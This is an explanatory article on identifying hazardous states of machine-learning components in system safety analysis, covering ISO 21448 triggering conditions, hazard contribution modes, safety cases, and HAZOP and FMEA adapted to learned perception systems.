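# Identifying the Hazardous States of Machine-Learning Components in a System Safety Analysis

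## What a hazard is, and how a learned component contributes to one

Before a system goes into use, safety engineers carry out a hazard analysis to work out how it could hurt someone. They list the dangerous states the system could get into, trace the causes of each, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers developed the classic techniques for electromechanical machines and, later, hand-written software. Many systems now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A learned component might find pedestrians in a camera image, flag a suspicious patch on an X-ray, or help keep an unmanned aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway.

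A learned component cannot injure anyone by itself. A pedestrian detector turns pixels into a list of boxes, and harm occurs only when a vehicle moves according to that list and hits someone. For this reason, *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software that includes machine learning, treats safety as a property of whole systems and holds that a model by itself cannot be unsafe. The analyst has to find combinations of component output and circumstance that put the surrounding system into a dangerous state.

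In automatic emergency braking, for example, a camera films the road, a learned detector marks the pedestrians, a planner estimates whether the vehicle will hit one of them, and a controller applies the brakes if the driver has not. Pedestrian braking systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27%, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), a news report on research by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The effect is negligible on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

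### Loss, hazard, error and failure

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one hazard analysis technique, defines a loss as anything that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, an abandoned mission or a leak of sensitive data. For emergency braking, the most important loss is the death or injury of a person.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss under some conditions of its surroundings. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, whether people die may depend on a release of radioactive material, the direction of the wind and how near the closest city is. The plant's engineers cannot control the wind or move the city, but they can prevent the release, so the release is the hazard. By the same reasoning, a hazard for emergency braking is that the vehicle approaches a person in its path without braking in time.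 "Brake failure" is unsuitable as a hazard because it names only one cause and would draw attention away from the others. "Vehicle in motion" is also unsuitable, because a hazard has to be a state that engineers want to prevent altogether, and a car has to move to be useful.

An error is a difference between a value that part of the system computes and the true or correct value. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, a fault can appear as an error, and an error can cause a failure (as reproduced in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*). *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts this sequence to learned components. In that model, a safety-related failure occurs when the learned component's output is wrong and the checks after it do not compensate, so an unsafe action can follow.

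Suppose the detector misses a woman standing on the pavement, waiting for a bus. Any evaluation of the detector would count this as an error, but the vehicle drives past her exactly as it would have with a perfect detector, and no hazard arises. If she is instead in the lane, two seconds ahead, and the detector misses her, the vehicle holds its speed towards her. The second case is a hazardous state of the learned component, meaning a combination of its outputs over time and the system's situation that brings about a hazard unless something intervenes.

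"Over time" matters in that definition. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so if the detector processes ten images a second, one missed image reduces the available braking distance by roughly 1.4 metres. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) point out in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that harder braking a moment later can often make up for that. If the miss persists during the whole approach, the car has no distance left in which to brake.

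A real accident shows how much the situation contributes to a hazard. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, and its software lost track of the pedestrian. This error would have had no further consequence if the robotaxi had stayed where it was, but it pulled over to the side of the road and dragged the pedestrian underneath it.

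A detector's error rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger it poses. The rate counts a miss on the pavement the same as a miss in the lane, so a detector with fewer errors overall could still make more of the dangerous ones. *Safety* borrows an older example from Leveson, a tank of flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank burst less often, but when it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve improves safety more, even if the walls are thinner.

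The last basic term is the operational design domain, the conditions of place, time, weather, speed and traffic in which engineers have designed the system to work. A highway assistant's domain might be motorways in daylight and good weather. Safety claims normally hold only inside the domain, so someone or something has to keep the system there. Pilots and drivers used to do this. Koopman and Widen argue that without a human driver, the vehicle has to enforce the limit itself and respond safely when a sudden change takes it outside the domain. A learned component may also have to help enforce the limit. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that if a vehicle relies on machine learning to check for fog, for example, the check will make errors of its own.

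### From a triggering condition to harm

The most widely used account of how a system can endanger people when nothing is broken comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). Engineers usually shorten the standard's subject to SOTIF. The standard's cause-and-effect model runs from the surroundings, through the component, to the vehicle and back out to the surroundings.

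A learned component's contribution to a hazard begins with a triggering condition, a specific circumstance that sets off the system's wrong reaction. Reflective clothing at night appears to be one. IIHS tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester with varying pedestrian clothing and lighting, and Automotive Dive reported that reflective strips hindered the braking systems of some of the cars. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* summarises separate tests by the motoring organisation AAA, in which high-visibility clothing at night improved avoidance in some cars and caused a complete loss of detection in others. Whether a circumstance is a triggering condition therefore depends on the weaknesses of the particular system.

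ISO calls that weakness a functional insufficiency, which can be in performance or in specification. The detector may have a low detection rate for people in reflective strips, or its specification may never have required it to detect them. The IIHS and AAA results do not show which, because both organisations tested whole cars. In either case, the triggering condition activates the insufficiency, the detector's output lacks a box, and the vehicle behaves hazardously by not braking. Harm occurs only if a person is in the lane and the driver does not brake either.

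ISO's own example is the opposite case, in which an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The example ends with the braking, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima list the hazard that unintended hard braking creates, a collision from behind.

| Step | A missed pedestrian | A road sign taken for a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Reflective strips on a dark road | Circumstances in which the sign resembles a vehicle |
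| Functional insufficiency | Low detection rate for such clothing | Low accuracy on such signs |
| Wrong output | No box around the person | A box around a vehicle that does not exist |
| Hazardous behaviour | Vehicle holds its speed | Vehicle brakes hard |
| Condition for harm | Person in the lane ahead | Another vehicle close behind |
| Last chance to avoid harm | Driver brakes, or person jumps clear | Following driver brakes or swerves |
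| Harm | Vehicle hits the person | Rear-end collision injures the occupants |

This chain also occurs in components that involve no learning. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) illustrates it with a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The weakness has no effect on a straight road, but a slower car ahead on a curve activates it, and the radar detects that car late.

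Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort the conditions in a scenario by whether they affect what the sensors receive and whether they affect how severe the outcome is. An obstacle's colour can affect only the camera image. Road friction affects only the outcome, by changing whether the vehicle can stop. The obstacle's presence affects both. An analyst should therefore vary the friction to learn how severe a missed detection could be, and vary the colour to learn how often misses occur.

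A driver can contribute to an accident at two points in the causal chain. Someone who switches on a motorway function in a city may cause the hazardous behaviour directly, because the vehicle may then fail to react to a stop sign. ISO treats such misuse as a potential triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep does not cause a wrong output, but removes the last chance to correct one. If the vehicle also has a camera that should detect the sleeping driver and fails to, the accident requires two insufficiencies, each with its own triggering condition.

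*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) shows that the model's definitions are circular. ISO defines hazards, functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions in terms of hazardous behaviour, but never defines hazardous behaviour itself. Deriving a definition from the standard's diagrams requires those same three terms. In practice, analysts can easily avoid this circularity by first writing down the hazards as concrete states, as Leveson and Thomas do. Hazardous behaviour is then any vehicle behaviour that brings about one of those states.

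### When the system does what its specification asks

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) limits the scope of ISO 26262 to hazards that arise from malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems. A system malfunctions when it departs from its design intent, whether because a chip fails at random or because a programmer made a systematic mistake. ISO 26262 therefore applies if the vehicle does not brake for the woman in the lane because the camera's cable broke, while ISO 21448 applies if the cable, the chip and the code all work as their designers intended and the detector still misses her.

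Even in a system without learned components, the intended function is not always safe. The older standard assumes it is and therefore considers only deviations from it. Leveson and Thomas describe the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut off the descent engines on touchdown. The touchdown sensors produced false signals when the landing legs unfolded, which was expected but missing from the software requirements. The engines shut down 40 metres above the surface, although no component had failed in the ordinary sense.

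ISO 21448 concedes that functional insufficiencies could be regarded as a kind of systematic fault, but justifies a separate standard on the ground that the remedies differ. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI elements in vehicles. It leaves hazard analysis to vehicle-level engineering, which fits the principle that components do not have hazards of their own. ISO lists ISO 21448 as due for revision, and ISO/PAS 8800 has had the same status code since February 2026.

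Koopman and Widen think all of this is still too narrow for driverless vehicles. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents with robotaxis. When robotaxis interfered with emergency crews, it was often because they had stopped in a situation they could not handle safely. Stopping lowers the risk of a crash, but it can also delay an ambulance. An analyst who lists only crashes as losses will count the stop as a success even when it causes such a delay.

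### Why learned components strain the older methods

Traditional analysis divides a system into parts, studies how each part can fail, and combines the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this method requires that the parts operate independently and behave the same in isolation as they do together, and that failures be random events with assignable probabilities. Ordinary software already violates these conditions, and learned components violate them in further ways.

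A learned component usually has no full specification to depart from. Burton points out that the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open what characteristics make something a pedestrian, from what distance and with how much of the body hidden detection must work, and how many consecutive misclassifications are tolerable. Even with those answers, nobody can state the correct output for every possible image. The training data stand in for the missing specification, but the National Academies note that these data will always be incomplete because no one can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the model behaving sensibly on inputs that fall between its training examples.

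Inspecting a learned component helps less than inspecting ordinary code. An engineer can read a braking rule and see that it has the wrong threshold, but a large neural network has no line that defines a pedestrian. The National Academies cite a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. It would have scored well on any test set in which the bears stood in snow. The same report finds that mathematical verification does not scale to large networks and covers only narrow classes of disturbance, so engineers have to rely on testing.

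Errors also depend on the input, so a failure rate measured on one set of inputs may not hold on another. A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 100 by day and 1 in 5 by night would miss about 2% of pedestrians on a test set with 5% night scenes. The same detector would miss 8.6% on a route where 40% of the driving is at night. Burton points out that a failure rate is always relative to how often each kind of input occurs, and that for a complex domain such as driving nobody can know that distribution exactly. The same problem arises in medicine when a hospital with a different mix of patients adopts a model trained elsewhere.

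The errors are also not independent. If ten consecutive images show a person in a dark coat on an unlit road, whatever hid the person in the first is likely to hide them in the tenth. If the misses were independent, with a 1 in 10 chance for each image, the probability of ten in a row would be one in ten billion. A fault tree that multiplies the per-image probabilities could therefore underestimate the risk by many orders of magnitude.

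### Working down from the hazard and up from the component

Engineers can search for hazardous states in two directions. Top-down analysis, which *Safety* calls backward and Burton calls deductive, starts at the hazard and works back to its possible causes. Suppose the hazard is that the vehicle closes on a person without braking in time. The brakes may be worn, or the controller may have received no command. If there was no command, the planner may have predicted no collision because the detector missed the person, found them too late, or placed them on the pavement. Engineers often draw the result as a fault tree, with the hazard at the root.

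In a bottom-up analysis, the analyst starts at the component, lists the ways the detector's output could be wrong, and traces the effects of each error upwards to see whether a hazard results. For example, if the detector detects a person who isn't there, the vehicle brakes needlessly, which is a nuisance in an empty street but a hazard in dense motorway traffic. Analysts usually use guide words and failure-mode tables to make this search systematic.

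Working down and working up each compensate for a weakness in the other. Working down focuses effort on errors that matter and brings in causes outside the learned component, but it can only explain hazards that are already on the list. Someone who had thought only about hitting pedestrians would never reach the phantom pedestrian described above. Working up does reach it, but requires examining many errors that turn out to be harmless. It also tends to start with departures from a requirement, so it can miss output that meets its requirement but still contributes to a hazard. *Safety* recommends interleaving the two and cautions that no technique guarantees a complete list, so engineers also have to search for unsafe scenarios that nobody has thought of.

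Both directions need a description of the system around the component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use cancer screening to show why. How well a model must read X-rays depends on how closely an independent clinician checks its output. A careful clinician may catch a tumour that the model missed, but without that check the patient goes home untreated.

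### The safety case

The results of a hazard analysis go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Hawkins and colleagues adopt this common definition, which Koopman and Widen trace to the defence standard Def Stan 00-56. The argument is a tree with a claim such as "the braking system is acceptably safe on urban roads" at the top, narrower claims below it, often one for each hazard, and evidence such as test results, design reviews and field records at the bottom.

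Koopman and Widen observe that UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, leaves whoever writes the safety case to define what "safe" means and then show that the system achieves it. UL 4600 does at least direct attention to the vehicle's total risk. Under ISO 26262, manufacturers tend to judge each hazard separately, and nothing explicitly requires them to add up the risks.

In their top-level claim, Hawkins and colleagues claim only that a learned component satisfies the safety requirements the system's engineers have given it, in the environment they have described. They state as an assumption that those requirements are the right ones, and leave the proof to the safety case for the whole system. If the engineers overlooked a hazard, every claim about the detector can be true and well supported while the vehicle remains dangerous.

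## Four ways a learned component's output can contribute to a hazard

In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) proposed a bottom-up classification of the ways a learned component's output can bring the surrounding system into a hazardous state. They call each way a hazard contribution mode. The classification covers hazardous output whether or not the output meets its requirement.

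A learned component's output is expected if the component performs at least as well as it did in validation, the checks that engineers run on a model before deployment, on inputs that the system's requirements cover. Output is unexpected if nobody anticipated it and it did not appear in validation. Output is also either accurate or with error, which gives four combinations: expected and accurate, expected with error, unexpected and accurate, and unexpected with error. Each counts as a hazard contribution mode only when the output leads to a hazard, and most accurate output does not.

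Smith and colleagues hypothesise that the modes apply to every kind of machine learning, and to business software as well as vehicles. Their four worked examples all come from cars and aircraft, so they offer little support for applying the modes to business software.

### The accuracy bound, the requirement and the safety threshold

Whether an output is accurate, whether it meets its requirement and whether it is safe are separate judgements, each with its own limit. The first two depend on the output's error, which is measured from the true value if it is known, and otherwise from the best value according to the training objective.

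The accuracy bound is the largest error an output can have and still count as accurate. The requirement sets the largest error that engineers will accept in operation. An output whose error falls between the two is inaccurate but operationally acceptable, and one whose error exceeds the requirement has failed. Smith and colleagues classify both kinds of output as "with error". The safety threshold is the error at which the system enters a hazardous state. Engineers have to derive it from the vehicle and its surroundings, so it can be smaller than the accuracy bound or much larger than the requirement.

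Suppose that a learned component estimates how far a car is from the centre of its lane, and a controller steers until the estimate is zero. The accuracy bound is 0.4 m and the requirement is 0.6 m. If the estimate is constantly wrong by some amount, the car settles that far off centre. A car 1.9 m wide has 0.8 m to spare on each side in a lane of 3.5 m, so 0.8 m is the safety threshold there. Where roadworks narrow the lane to 2.5 m, the threshold falls to 0.3 m. (All these figures are invented for illustration.)

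| Constant error | Judged by the component's own limits | Lane of 3.5 m (threshold 0.8 m) | Lane of 2.5 m (threshold 0.3 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | Accurate | Safe | Safe |
| 0.35 m | Accurate | Safe | Unsafe |
| 0.50 m | Inaccurate, meets the requirement | Safe | Unsafe |
| 0.70 m | Failed | Safe | Unsafe |
| 0.90 m | Failed | Unsafe | Unsafe |

In the narrow lane, an error of 0.35 m meets the accuracy requirement but puts the car 5 cm over the line. In the wide lane, an error of 0.7 m violates the requirement but leaves the car 10 cm inside the line. An engineer who lists only departures from the requirement would therefore record the harmless 0.7 m error and overlook the dangerous 0.35 m one. Failure modes and hazard contribution modes thus overlap but are not the same. Smith and colleagues want engineers to use their modes to supplement failure mode and effects analysis, the standard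 table-based method for tracing component failures.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) similarly criticises the standard for covering only malfunctioning behaviour, and recommends widening the definition of a hazard to include harm from interactions between people and the vehicle. For example, a driver may become complacent because they think an assistance system is smarter than it is.

The component and its specification are the same in both lanes of the example, and only the lane width differs. A team that wants a single safety threshold for the estimator therefore has to use the one for the narrowest lane in the operational design domain, or restrict the domain to wider lanes.

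The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. Smith and colleagues explain the limits with a diagram in which the unsafe region lies on only one side of the optimal value, so a less accurate output is safe while a more accurate one is unsafe. For example, if a lane has oncoming traffic on its left and a wide hard shoulder on its right, a large drift to the right is less dangerous than a small one to the left.

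Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram is a simplification. A lane offset has a scale in metres, but a pedestrian detector's output does not, and classification may need regions or more complicated surfaces instead of a single threshold. The limits also apply to one output at a time, so whoever sets the threshold still has to consider how long an error lasts.

### An example of each mode

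Lane keeping shows how an expected and accurate output can contribute to a hazard. At roadworks, a crew has removed the old lane markings or put temporary ones beside them. The component detects the old markings, which are still visible, and correctly measures the distance to them. The car then follows the old lane and may drift into another car's lane. According to Smith and colleagues, this mode arises when the system's safety analysis has identified a condition that leads to a hazard, but the developers did not account for it in the training data, the test data or the training objective.

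The same function can produce expected output with error on an ordinary road. Sensors have measurement errors, the camera may sit at a slightly wrong angle, and the software that prepares and merges the sensor data adds more errors. If developers did not consider how these errors combine, the component may place the lane boundary farther away than it is, so that a correction meant to keep the car in its lane moves it out of the lane. An attacker who manipulates the input can cause the same effect.

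Smith and colleagues name three causes of this mode: training data that sample the relevant conditions poorly, a training objective that takes too little account of the safety threshold, and validation that omits conditions affecting the mode. The objective matters because training usually minimises average error. If narrow lanes make up 1% of the images, the estimator can be inaccurate on all of them and still have a low average error.

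The example of unexpected and accurate output is an unmanned aircraft that learned to avoid collisions by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. It learned to avoid other aircraft by banking left, which works well in many situations. Then a human-piloted aircraft appears head-on at short range. The rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. The human pilot does so, but the unmanned aircraft banks left, so both move towards the same side. Banking left earned the maximum reward in training, so it is accurate by the scheme's definition.

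Smith and colleagues suspect two causes here in addition to those of the expected and accurate mode. One is insufficient validation, such as tests that cover too few collision geometries, aircraft types and speeds. The other is dataset shift, a difference between the training data and the data encountered in operation.

The last example is a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, in poor visibility. The detector performed well on average in validation, but it misses this person, and the vehicle does not brake. Smith and colleagues classify the miss as unexpected with error and attribute it to covariate shift, a form of dataset shift in which the inputs follow a different distribution from the training data. They distinguish it from prior shift, in which the distribution of outputs changes, and concept shift, in which the relationship between inputs and outputs changes. For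 example, a lane detector would face concept shift if a country began using yellow lines to overrule white ones.

Expected and unexpected cases are hard to tell apart in these examples. The removed markings and the dark clothes were both poorly represented in the data, but Smith and colleagues call one case expected and the other unexpected. The most charitable reading is that the safety analysts knew about roadworks and nobody had thought of the camouflaged pedestrian. The mode then depends on what the team knew, and the same miss by the same detector changes mode once somebody writes it down. Few teams could call the pedestrian case unexpected today, since the danger to pedestrians on dark roads is well known. Gupta (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)*, noticed a related weakness, which is that the scheme's definition of normal operating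 conditions needs refinement before anyone can apply the scheme correctly.

### How the mode guides mitigation

The distinction between expected and unexpected modes still helps developers decide what to do. They can prepare for a known condition by collecting images of it, but they cannot do this for one nobody has thought of. Smith and colleagues therefore think prevention during development may be enough to manage the expected modes, while managing the unexpected ones will rely more on detection and recovery in operation.

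To prevent output that is accurate but hazardous, they recommend that developers put every known precursor of a hazard into the training and validation data, add a penalty for it to the training objective, and test the model on it thoroughly. For roadworks, developers would collect many images with half-erased lines and label each with the boundary that currently applies. If they have changed the objective, they should then run robustness tests to check that the change had the intended effect.

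To address hazardous output with error, developers first need a valid safety threshold. They can then choose data near it, build it into the objective and measure test results against it. In the lane example, they could penalise an error of 0.35 m heavily in a narrow lane and lightly in a wide one. They would also report the number of errors above 0.3 m in narrow lanes, because an average over all roads would hide them.

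Preventive work also reduces the unexpected modes somewhat, because some of the causes are the same. Smith and colleagues add a fuller description of the operating environment, evidence that the data are relevant, balanced, complete and accurate, and validation that fits the context of use. The system must also cope with dangerous output when it occurs. A runtime monitor can check for outputs that violate the safety bounds, and a fail-safe mechanism can disengage the component when confidence in it is too low. Engineers can also build the same function in two different ways and have the system check whether the two versions disagree.

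Smith and colleagues mention difficulties with some of these measures but do not resolve them. Diverse training data are generally useful, but if developers add them carelessly, training may not converge. Formal analysis of robustness may be of little use against risks with very small probabilities.

The mode is less useful for choosing a safety measure once someone has discovered the problem. The left-banking aircraft belongs to an unexpected mode, which suggests using monitors and recovery. But an engineer who has read the example can take a preventive measure instead, probably with little effort, by adding the right-hand rule to the reward. Monitors are for problems that remain undiscovered. Smith and colleagues report no trial in which a team used the modes on a real system, so the paper doesn't show whether sorting outputs by mode leads to better choices than an ordinary list of failures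 would.

### The argument that accurate output is safe enough

An engineer who has dealt with a mode still has to justify that claim in the safety case. Smith and colleagues offer an argument pattern for this, a template with blanks for the component, the hazard and other details. They drew it in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram style for safety arguments, and an engineer fills it in once for each hazard the component could contribute to. They print only the pattern for the expected and accurate mode and say that the other three follow a similar rationale.

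The top-level claim is that the engineers have acceptably managed this mode for the component in question. To support it, they must show that each of the component's outputs is either not hazardous when accurate or masked by the system once its value exceeds the safety threshold. They also argue that they have mitigated each general cause of the mode, for instance with training data that include the known precursors.

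In the wide lane, the lane estimator's accurate output is off by at most 0.4 m, which is below the 0.8 m threshold, so the engineer can show that accurate output is not hazardous. In the narrow lane, the threshold is 0.3 m, and the error in accurate output can exceed it. The engineer then has to argue that the system masks the output, perhaps by discarding the estimate and slowing down.

Masking works only if the system can detect when an output violates its safety threshold, an assumption that Smith and colleagues wrote into the pattern. This is a strong assumption for the lane estimator, because its error is the difference between its estimate and the car's true position in the lane, and a car that had its true position from another source would hardly need the estimator. At the roadworks, the estimator would report a steady and plausible value, so a check for implausible values would not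 catch the error. A second network trained on similar roads might also follow the old line and produce a matching estimate. To detect the error, the system needs information from a different source, such as an up-to-date map of the roadworks or the paths of the cars ahead.

The assumption therefore matters most for output that is both accurate and hazardous, which is the kind the pattern describes. An engineer who uses the pattern needs separate evidence for the assumption. Tests could provide some of it, for example by measuring how often the monitor reacts to recordings of old lane markings.

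*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) extends earlier assurance measures for learned components to quantify how much confidence is justified in a whole system that contains them. Such a measure could trigger the fail-safe mechanism described above. At the roadworks, though, it would help only if confidence dropped when the estimator followed a clearly visible but outdated line.

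The pattern also leaves out interactions between components. Smith and colleagues combine the arguments for the four modes by inferring that if engineers have managed every mode, they have managed the component's whole contribution to the hazard. They concede that this is only part of the assurance, because a component's contribution often depends on other components. Suppose that in the narrow lane the estimator is wrong by 0.25 m and the steering controller strays another 0.1 m in the same direction. Each error is within the 0.3 m margin, so a separate argument about each component could succeed, but together the errors put the car 5 cm over the line.

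The remedy is to divide the 0.3 m between the estimator and the controller in advance. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the need to apportion the system's threshold this way, but for simplicity they treat the system's threshold and the component's as equal. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) observe that the aviation literature gives practitioners relatively little guidance on how a system's architecture affects the allocation of safety requirements.

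### Accurate according to which description of the task?

Whether the component was correct to detect the removed marking depends on what it was supposed to find. If its task is to find painted lines and measure the distance to them, its output at the roadworks is accurate. If its task is to find the boundary of the lane that currently applies, and the old line lies 0.9 m from the new one, the same output is wrong by 0.9 m. The case then belongs under "with error" instead of "accurate", and the output fails the 0.6 m requirement.

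Similarly, the aircraft's left bank was accurate because the reward did not contain the right-hand rule. If the reward had contained the rule, the same manoeuvre would have been an error.

Among the accurate modes, the removed marking and the aircraft seem to be just badly described tasks that an engineer with a good specification would find in an ordinary failure analysis. ISO 21448 would call them insufficiencies of specification. For the error of 0.35 m in the narrow lane, however, the task description is fine and everyone agrees on the true offset, but the tolerance is too loose for the road.

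The category is useful even where the objection holds, because engineers rarely know in advance that their specification is bad. To fill in a row for accurate but hazardous output, an analyst must imagine the component doing exactly what its developers trained it to do, and then look for a situation in which someone gets hurt. That could expose both the wrong reference in the roadworks case and the loose tolerance in the narrow lane. Fixing a wrong reference takes new labels or a new reward, while fixing a loose tolerance takes a tighter requirement or a smaller operational design domain.

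### What the authors did next

Smith and colleagues planned to refine the modes and build templates for them into AdvoCATE, their software tool for writing safety cases. The scheme seems to have had little influence. Oak Ridge's publication record for *Hazard contribution modes of machine learning components* lists two citations in the Scopus database. Denney and Pai have continued to work on the safety of learned components, but mostly using other concepts.

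*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla et al., 2023) sorts the data that a component can encounter by its relation to the operational design domain, rather than into "expected" and "unexpected". *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat et al., 2024), a NASA report, summarises the categories. Edge and corner cases lie at the limits of the domain, and outliers lie outside it. A novelty is an input that the engineers wrongly included in or excluded from the domain, which reveals a deficiency in how they specified it. For example, roadworks would be a novelty if the domain should have included them but did not. Analysts can then examine how each category could contribute to hazards. These categories are easier to apply than "expected" and "unexpected"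 because an analyst can compare an input with a written domain more easily than with what a team once anticipated.

Agogino and colleagues use one limit instead of three. They treat an output as correct if its error is within the bounds stated in the requirements, and as failed otherwise. They want engineers to set those bounds so that the component violates its requirements less often than its safety target allows. If engineers succeed, accurate but unsafe output should become rare, because the requirement already reflects the safety threshold. In the lane example, engineers would have to tighten the requirement from 0.6 m to 0.3 m or exclude the narrow lane. However, an analyst who uses only one limit has no category for output that meets its requirement but is still dangerous, and so has less reason to look for it.

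*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) goes furthest in this direction by treating every incorrect response of a model as a failure and deriving the tolerable failure probability from a safety objective for the aircraft. The paper does not cite the 2020 scheme. Its example is a detector that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the crew. The system considers 12 images at a time and confirms a sign if the detector has found it in at least 6 of them. Missing a sign in one image is a failure by Pai's definition, but the crew still gets a warning unless the detector misses the sign in at least 7 of the 12.

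## Listing deviations with guide words and failure-mode tables

The four hazard contribution modes help an analyst sort dangerous outputs, but the analyst still has to find them. Safety engineers have long used two procedures to search systematically from the component upwards. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies a list of guide words to everything that flows through the system. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team goes through the system's parts, or the steps of a process, and records how each could fail. Researchers have adapted both to learned components.

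### How a HAZOP works

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP in the 1970s for plants in which liquids and gases flow through pipes. A HAZOP team looks for deviations from what the designers intended, and forms each one by combining an item, a parameter and a guide word. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) illustrates this with a valve. The team takes the valve as its item, picks flow as the parameter and adds the guide word "too much", which describes a valve that lets through more than the designers intended.

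*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in four steps. First, the team defines the scope of the study and brings in experts on the system's design, operation and maintenance. It then divides the system into nodes, each with its own function, and draws the flows between them. Next, it combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of" with the attributes of each node and decides what each combination would mean. Finally, for every deviation that could cause harm, the team records the hazard, the possible causes and measures to prevent the deviation or limit its effects.

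In emergency braking, the nodes could be the camera, the detector, the planner and the brake controller. The flow from the detector to the planner is a list of boxes, each marking a person in the image. Three illustrative rows for that flow:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Hazard | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No box around a person in the lane | Dark clothing on an unlit road | Vehicle approaches the person without braking | A radar that can trigger the brakes without the camera |
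| More | A box around a person who does not exist | A life-size figure on a poster | Vehicle brakes hard with another close behind | Brake hard only after five consecutive images with the box |
| Part of | A box around the upper body only | A parked car hides the legs | Vehicle brakes too late because the planner places the person too far away | Take the distance from the radar |

The "part of" row applies to planners that estimate distance from where the bottom of the box meets the road. If the box ends at the person's waist, its lower edge is higher in the image, where the road is farther away, so the planner overestimates the distance. Someone who thought only of missed and phantom pedestrians could easily overlook this error, because the detector did find the person.

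The mitigation in the "more" row, which guards against phantom pedestrians, also delays braking for real ones. If the detector processes ten images a second, the fifth image arrives 0.4 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 5.6 metres in that time. The team therefore has to add a row for late braking.

The guide words determine which deviations the team thinks about. The 2018 paper on the protective vehicle points out that the standard list has no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle, so engineers need to modify HAZOP somewhat before using it there. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) adds that nobody has a systematic method for adapting the words to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever adapts them.

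### Guide words for perception

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapted the guide words for systems that use sensor data to build a picture of their surroundings, called a "world model". They examine the point at which the system passes this model to its decision-making component. That component has to treat the model as true because it has nothing to check it against, so even if its planning is sound, it can act dangerously when the model omits a person.

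Molloy and McDermid started with eleven classic guide words. They dropped "before" and "after" because the contents of the world model matter, but the order in which the system identified them does not. They adapted the other nine to perception. "Other than" became a wrong label, as when a Tesla classified the moon as an amber traffic light. "More" became extra detections, as when a system meant to find the painted centre lines of taxiways also picked up the joins in the concrete. "Reverse" became a change of sign, as when a system reports that an approaching pedestrian is walking away.

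They also added "intermittent", for an object that the system finds, loses and finds again, or whose classification keeps changing. Before an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its system repeatedly reclassified her and identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded its record of the object's movement, so at one point it predicted that she would move along the left-turn lanes instead of across the road. A changing label would have been less dangerous in a system that kept this record, so an analyst has to know how the next component uses an output before deciding whether a deviation is hazardous.

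For this reason, Molloy and McDermid first describe a scenario, including the type of road, the system's goal, the permitted weather and the hazards already known from analysis of the whole vehicle. They then fill in the table for that scenario. In their lane-centring example, "as well as" applied to the drivable area means that the car treats some additional surface as road. It may then drive on the hard shoulder of a motorway, enter a cycle lane on a smaller main road, or mount the pavement in a town.

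Each row can lead to a requirement, called a derived safety requirement. If a forward-facing radar reports a negative distance to the car in front, that car would have to be inside or behind the vehicle carrying the radar, so the system must reject the value. If an output is missing, the requirement may be for the sensor to diagnose its own failure or for the system to compare it with another sensor. Other requirements may affect the learned component directly, through its training data or its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. For a value that is too high or too low, the requirement is a permitted error, which engineers can check in tests.

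Molloy and McDermid expect the objection that competent designers would find these problems anyway. They reply that designers evidently miss some, because cars already on the road have malfunctioned in these ways. This is a good argument for some systematic analysis but weaker evidence for their particular guide words, because they chose the words after studying such malfunctions and did not test whether a team using them would have predicted any.

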